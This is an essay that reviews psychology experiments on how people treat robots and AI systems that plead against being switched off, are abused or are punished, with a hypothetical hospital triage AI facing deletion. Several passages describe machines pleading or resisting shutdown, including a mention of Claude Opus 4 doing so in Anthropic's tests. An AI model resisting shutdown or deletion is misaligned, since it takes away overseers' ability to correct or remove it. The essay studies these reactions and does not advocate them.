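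Whether the robot had been chatty did not significantly affect the decision. It did affect how long people hesitated, but not in the way the researchers had expected. The table shows how many seconds, on average, participants took before first trying to switch the robot off.

| | The robot objected | The robot was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty robot | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Robot that kept to the task | 14.4 | 4.3 |

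Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people were surprised when a robot that had seemed like just a machine suddenly pleaded with them. But the times in that group varied enormously, so a few very slow participants may account for much of the average. The table also excludes people who never tried to switch the robot off, who were presumably the most reluctant.

Some of the 13 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it or didn't want to act against its will. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were afraid of doing something wrong or simply said they had a choice, so the 13 weren't necessarily all acting out of mercy. The people who switched it off may not have felt entirely free, because on average participants rated the announcement about halfway between a request and a free choice.

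Among people with strongly negative attitudes to robots, the objection also made little difference to how long they hesitated. If this holds for AI systems, an objection would have the least effect on the people most hostile to them.

AI systems can now make pleas like this without an experimenter's script, as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's tests. In this experiment, 30 of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea still tried to switch it off, even though it had just spent ten minutes being helpful. If the triage system made the same plea after the death in the waiting room, the woman's brother might hear it as an attempt to escape responsibility.

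Being useful may protect a robot a little. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier study by Christoph Bartneck and others in which participants played a cooperative game with a robot and then had to switch it off. They hesitated three times as long if the robot had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions. However, people can hesitate without giving anything up and still switch the robot off.

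### Following orders to hurt a robot

Bartneck and other colleagues also repeated one of Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which participants had to give a "student" increasingly strong electric shocks for making mistakes. In the version they copied, 40% of Milgram's participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts, wrongly believing that a man was receiving the shocks. When the student was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum. According to Horstmann and colleagues, the participants showed compassion for the robot and seemed uncomfortable, but continued when the experimenter urged them to.

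In another experiment, all participants destroyed a small robot with a hammer when told to. Most giggled or laughed as they hit it, possibly to relieve tension, since Milgram's participants had behaved similarly. The robot was a Microbug, a cheap, insect-shaped device, and people might find it harder to destroy something more lifelike.

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, point out that the hammer experiment may have measured obedience rather than a willingness to abuse robots. But obedience also matters when harsh measures are carried out. The brother can demand that the hospital delete the triage system, but an engineer will delete it because a manager has asked, and these experiments suggest that the engineer would probably comply even if it felt wrong.

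### Punishing a machine that has done wrong

In a few experiments, the machine did give people a reason to punish it. The clearest example is the money game run by Richard Ferdig and Punya Mishra, in which participants gave up part of their reward to punish a computer program that had cheated them. According to Ungless and colleagues, the program had divided a shared fund unfairly. Participants later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer.

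This looks more like retribution than any of the other motives. Losing the money couldn't disable the program, and participants don't seem to have thought it would care. Some may have only wanted to even out the two payments, although that would be strange, since the program can't spend money. In the survey by Lima and colleagues, however, participants mostly denied that punishing a machine would achieve retribution. People may punish in anger and realize only afterwards that it was pointless, and a questionnaire about punishment in general wouldn't show this.

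The stakes were low, however, and taking a computer's imaginary winnings is much less severe than deleting it. The experiment would be easy to repeat with a modern language model that can apologize or make excuses for the unfair split. The AI Harm Game repeats only part of this older work, because its machine pleads but hasn't cheated anybody.

In *Teaching Robots a Lesson*, Keijsers, Kazmi and colleagues (2019) investigated what makes people punish robots, after several public attacks on robots. In one, a drunk man knocked over a security robot in a California car park. Bartneck and Keijsers mention an experiment by Keijsers's group in which participants could punish a robot by reducing its power supply. Participants punished a physical robot less severely than a virtual copy of it.

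The triage system doesn't have even a virtual body, so people might be even harsher towards it, but they might also see less point in punishing it. Bartneck and Keijsers add that studies have had conflicting results on whether people respond differently to physical and virtual robots in general.

People also seem to care how they punish a machine. Rossmy, Völkel and colleagues (2020) studied punishment as a way for ordinary users to give feedback to a machine whose workings they don't understand. The researchers had 20 people try three ways of punishing a robot, one of which was to break its leg, and participants preferred the more abstract techniques. If that applies to AI systems, people who want to correct a system may be more comfortable with retraining it than with doing something that looks violent, but a study of 20 people is weak evidence.

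### Watching somebody else do it

Most people will never carry out a harsh measure against an AI system, but they may see or read about one. Bartneck and Keijsers studied how onlookers react, using a film in which people kick, hit and taunt either a man or a robot trying to move a box. The movements are identical in both versions because the makers filmed a man and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot. Of the 127 participants, 59 saw the man and 68 saw the robot.

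The two groups did not differ significantly in how unacceptable they thought the abuse was, but this doesn't mean that people care equally about men and robots. Nobody saw both versions, so participants who called kicking the robot "unacceptable" may have been comparing it with other ways of treating machines rather than with kicking a man.

At the end of the film, the victim, either a robot or a man, fights back. Participants judged the robot more harshly for this, mainly because they saw its response as more abusive than the man's. People may therefore show some mercy to a robot that begs but withdraw it if the robot uses force, even if people tormented it first. This matters for AI systems that resist shutdown, although the robot in the film attacked people rather than just trying to stay on.

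### Does being harmed make a robot seem more human?

In 2015 somebody beheaded hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, in a park in Philadelphia, and many people expressed sympathy for it on social media. Their reaction is an example of what psychologists call the harm-made mind, in which people see more of a mind in something when they learn that someone has deliberately harmed it. Swiderska and Küster asked about the reverse case, in which robots do the harm.

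In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) ran two vignette experiments with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about George, a robot whose caretaker either oiled its circuits or repeatedly stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. They thought George was more capable of feeling pain if the caretaker had stabbed it. This effect did not clearly depend on whether the story said George could detect and show emotions.

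The study found that the stabbing affected how much of a mind people saw in George in two opposite ways. It had a positive indirect effect, through ratings of George's capacity for pain, and a negative direct effect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the stabbing raises pain ratings by 0.6 points, and each extra point goes with a mind rating that is 0.5 points higher. The indirect effect is then +0.3. If, among people who give George the same pain rating, those who read about the stabbing rate its mind 0.2 points lower than those who read about the oil, the direct effect is -0.2 and the total effect is +0.1.

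Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both humanize and dehumanize a robot that someone has harmed. The conclusion about dehumanizing is less secure, because they randomly assigned whether the robot, George, was stabbed, but not how capable of pain people believed it was. People who saw more capacity for pain in George may have differed in other ways too.

If people saw deletion as cruelty, they might similarly start to think of the triage system as a victim. But George's tormentor was jealous or bored, and George had done nothing to provoke him. People who think that a punishment is deserved may not feel the same sympathy.

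Participants also judged the caretaker to be a less kind and helpful person in general if he had harmed the robot. This offers another possible explanation for the results of the AI Harm Game. People may spare a machine because they expect others to think badly of them for hurting it, regardless of whether they think it has feelings.

### Two papers about one group of participants

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed each of 201 people one of three short videos of robot abuse. In the first, someone broke the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the second, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot until it fell over, and in the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid. Software analysed participants' faces through their webcams while they watched.

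| Average | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Anger participants reported | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Guilt participants reported | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions on webcam | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Participants reported more anger about the two robots that walk upright. According to the paper's summary, they also reported more guilt about these robots, but the difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider was not statistically significant. The type of abuse also differed between robots, so people may have reacted to the kicking and taunting as well as to the robot's shape.

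People who watched the humanoid reported about as much anger as those who watched the two-legged robot, but the webcam data showed hardly any in their faces. They may have exaggerated their anger because it seemed the decent response, or felt it without showing it. Software that reads emotions from faces also makes mistakes, so the webcam data aren't necessarily more accurate than people's answers.

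*Whether We Care, How We Reason*, a 2026 paper by four of the same researchers, almost certainly describes the same participants, so it should not count as a second result. Both papers report on 201 people, with the same average age to two decimal places, the same numbers of men and women, the same videos and the same average anger.

The later paper also compares participants by moral outlook. It divided them into a more progressive half, who gave more weight to care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity, and a less progressive half. Most participants in both halves rejected protecting the spider. About 40% of the less progressive participants who had watched one of the upright robots supported some legal protection.

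Many participants in both halves cared less about the robot than about the character of the people who abused it. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" People with this worry could object to a mob smashing the hospital's computers but not to an engineer quietly deleting the triage program.

### Protests over GPT-4o

Outside the laboratory, some people have tried to save an AI system. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

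Participants in the AI Harm Game chose to hurt this same model in nearly half of all rounds. But the protesters had chosen to use GPT-4o, often for a long time, and many had come to depend on it or enjoy its company, while the players had encountered it for three rounds of a game. Protests also attract the people who feel most strongly, so they can't show how common such feelings are.

Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its public models, partly because of the same kind of attachment. The company says some users still value a particular model after a more capable one has replaced it.

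Neither case is evidence that people are lenient towards AI systems that do wrong. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o to make way for a newer product, and the protesters thought the model had done nothing to deserve removal. People who protest when a popular teacher retires may still want a teacher who hurt a child to be fired. To learn about leniency, researchers would have to find out whether users stay loyal to a model they like after it has seriously harmed someone.

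### Comparing behaviour with survey answers

People's stated beliefs about whether a machine can feel, or whether punishing it would work, do not reliably predict how they will treat it. Participants in the AI Harm Game often spared the AI even though they doubted that it could suffer. Ferdig and Mishra's participants punished a computer and then agreed that the punishment meant nothing to it.

Studying behaviour has an advantage over surveys because acting on a view can require a sacrifice. In the survey by Pauketat and colleagues, about three-quarters of those with an opinion favoured protecting sentient AIs from revenge. In the AI Harm Game, players had to give something up to be kind, and they did so about half the time. But the survey asked about machines that can suffer, which most players didn't think they were dealing with, and about revenge, which no player had a reason to want,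 so it would be unfair to call the difference hypocrisy.

Behavioural experiments reveal motives less well than surveys and vignettes do, because a single act can have many causes. Researchers can use surveys and vignettes to ask people for their reasons and to describe a death, which they could not stage in a laboratory.

Online surveys might exaggerate how harshly people would treat a machine in front of them. In the laboratory study by Lee and colleagues, people were unwilling to blame or punish the robot, and the researchers concluded that punishment is more likely online. Keijsers's group found that people punished a physical robot more mildly than a virtual one. Bartneck and Keijsers think people are unlikely to bully a robot when they know somebody is studying them, because they want to make a good impression.

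But few people will see a system like the triage program in person. If the brother starts a petition to have it deleted, those who sign will probably do so at home after reading a short description of what happened, much as people answer online surveys.
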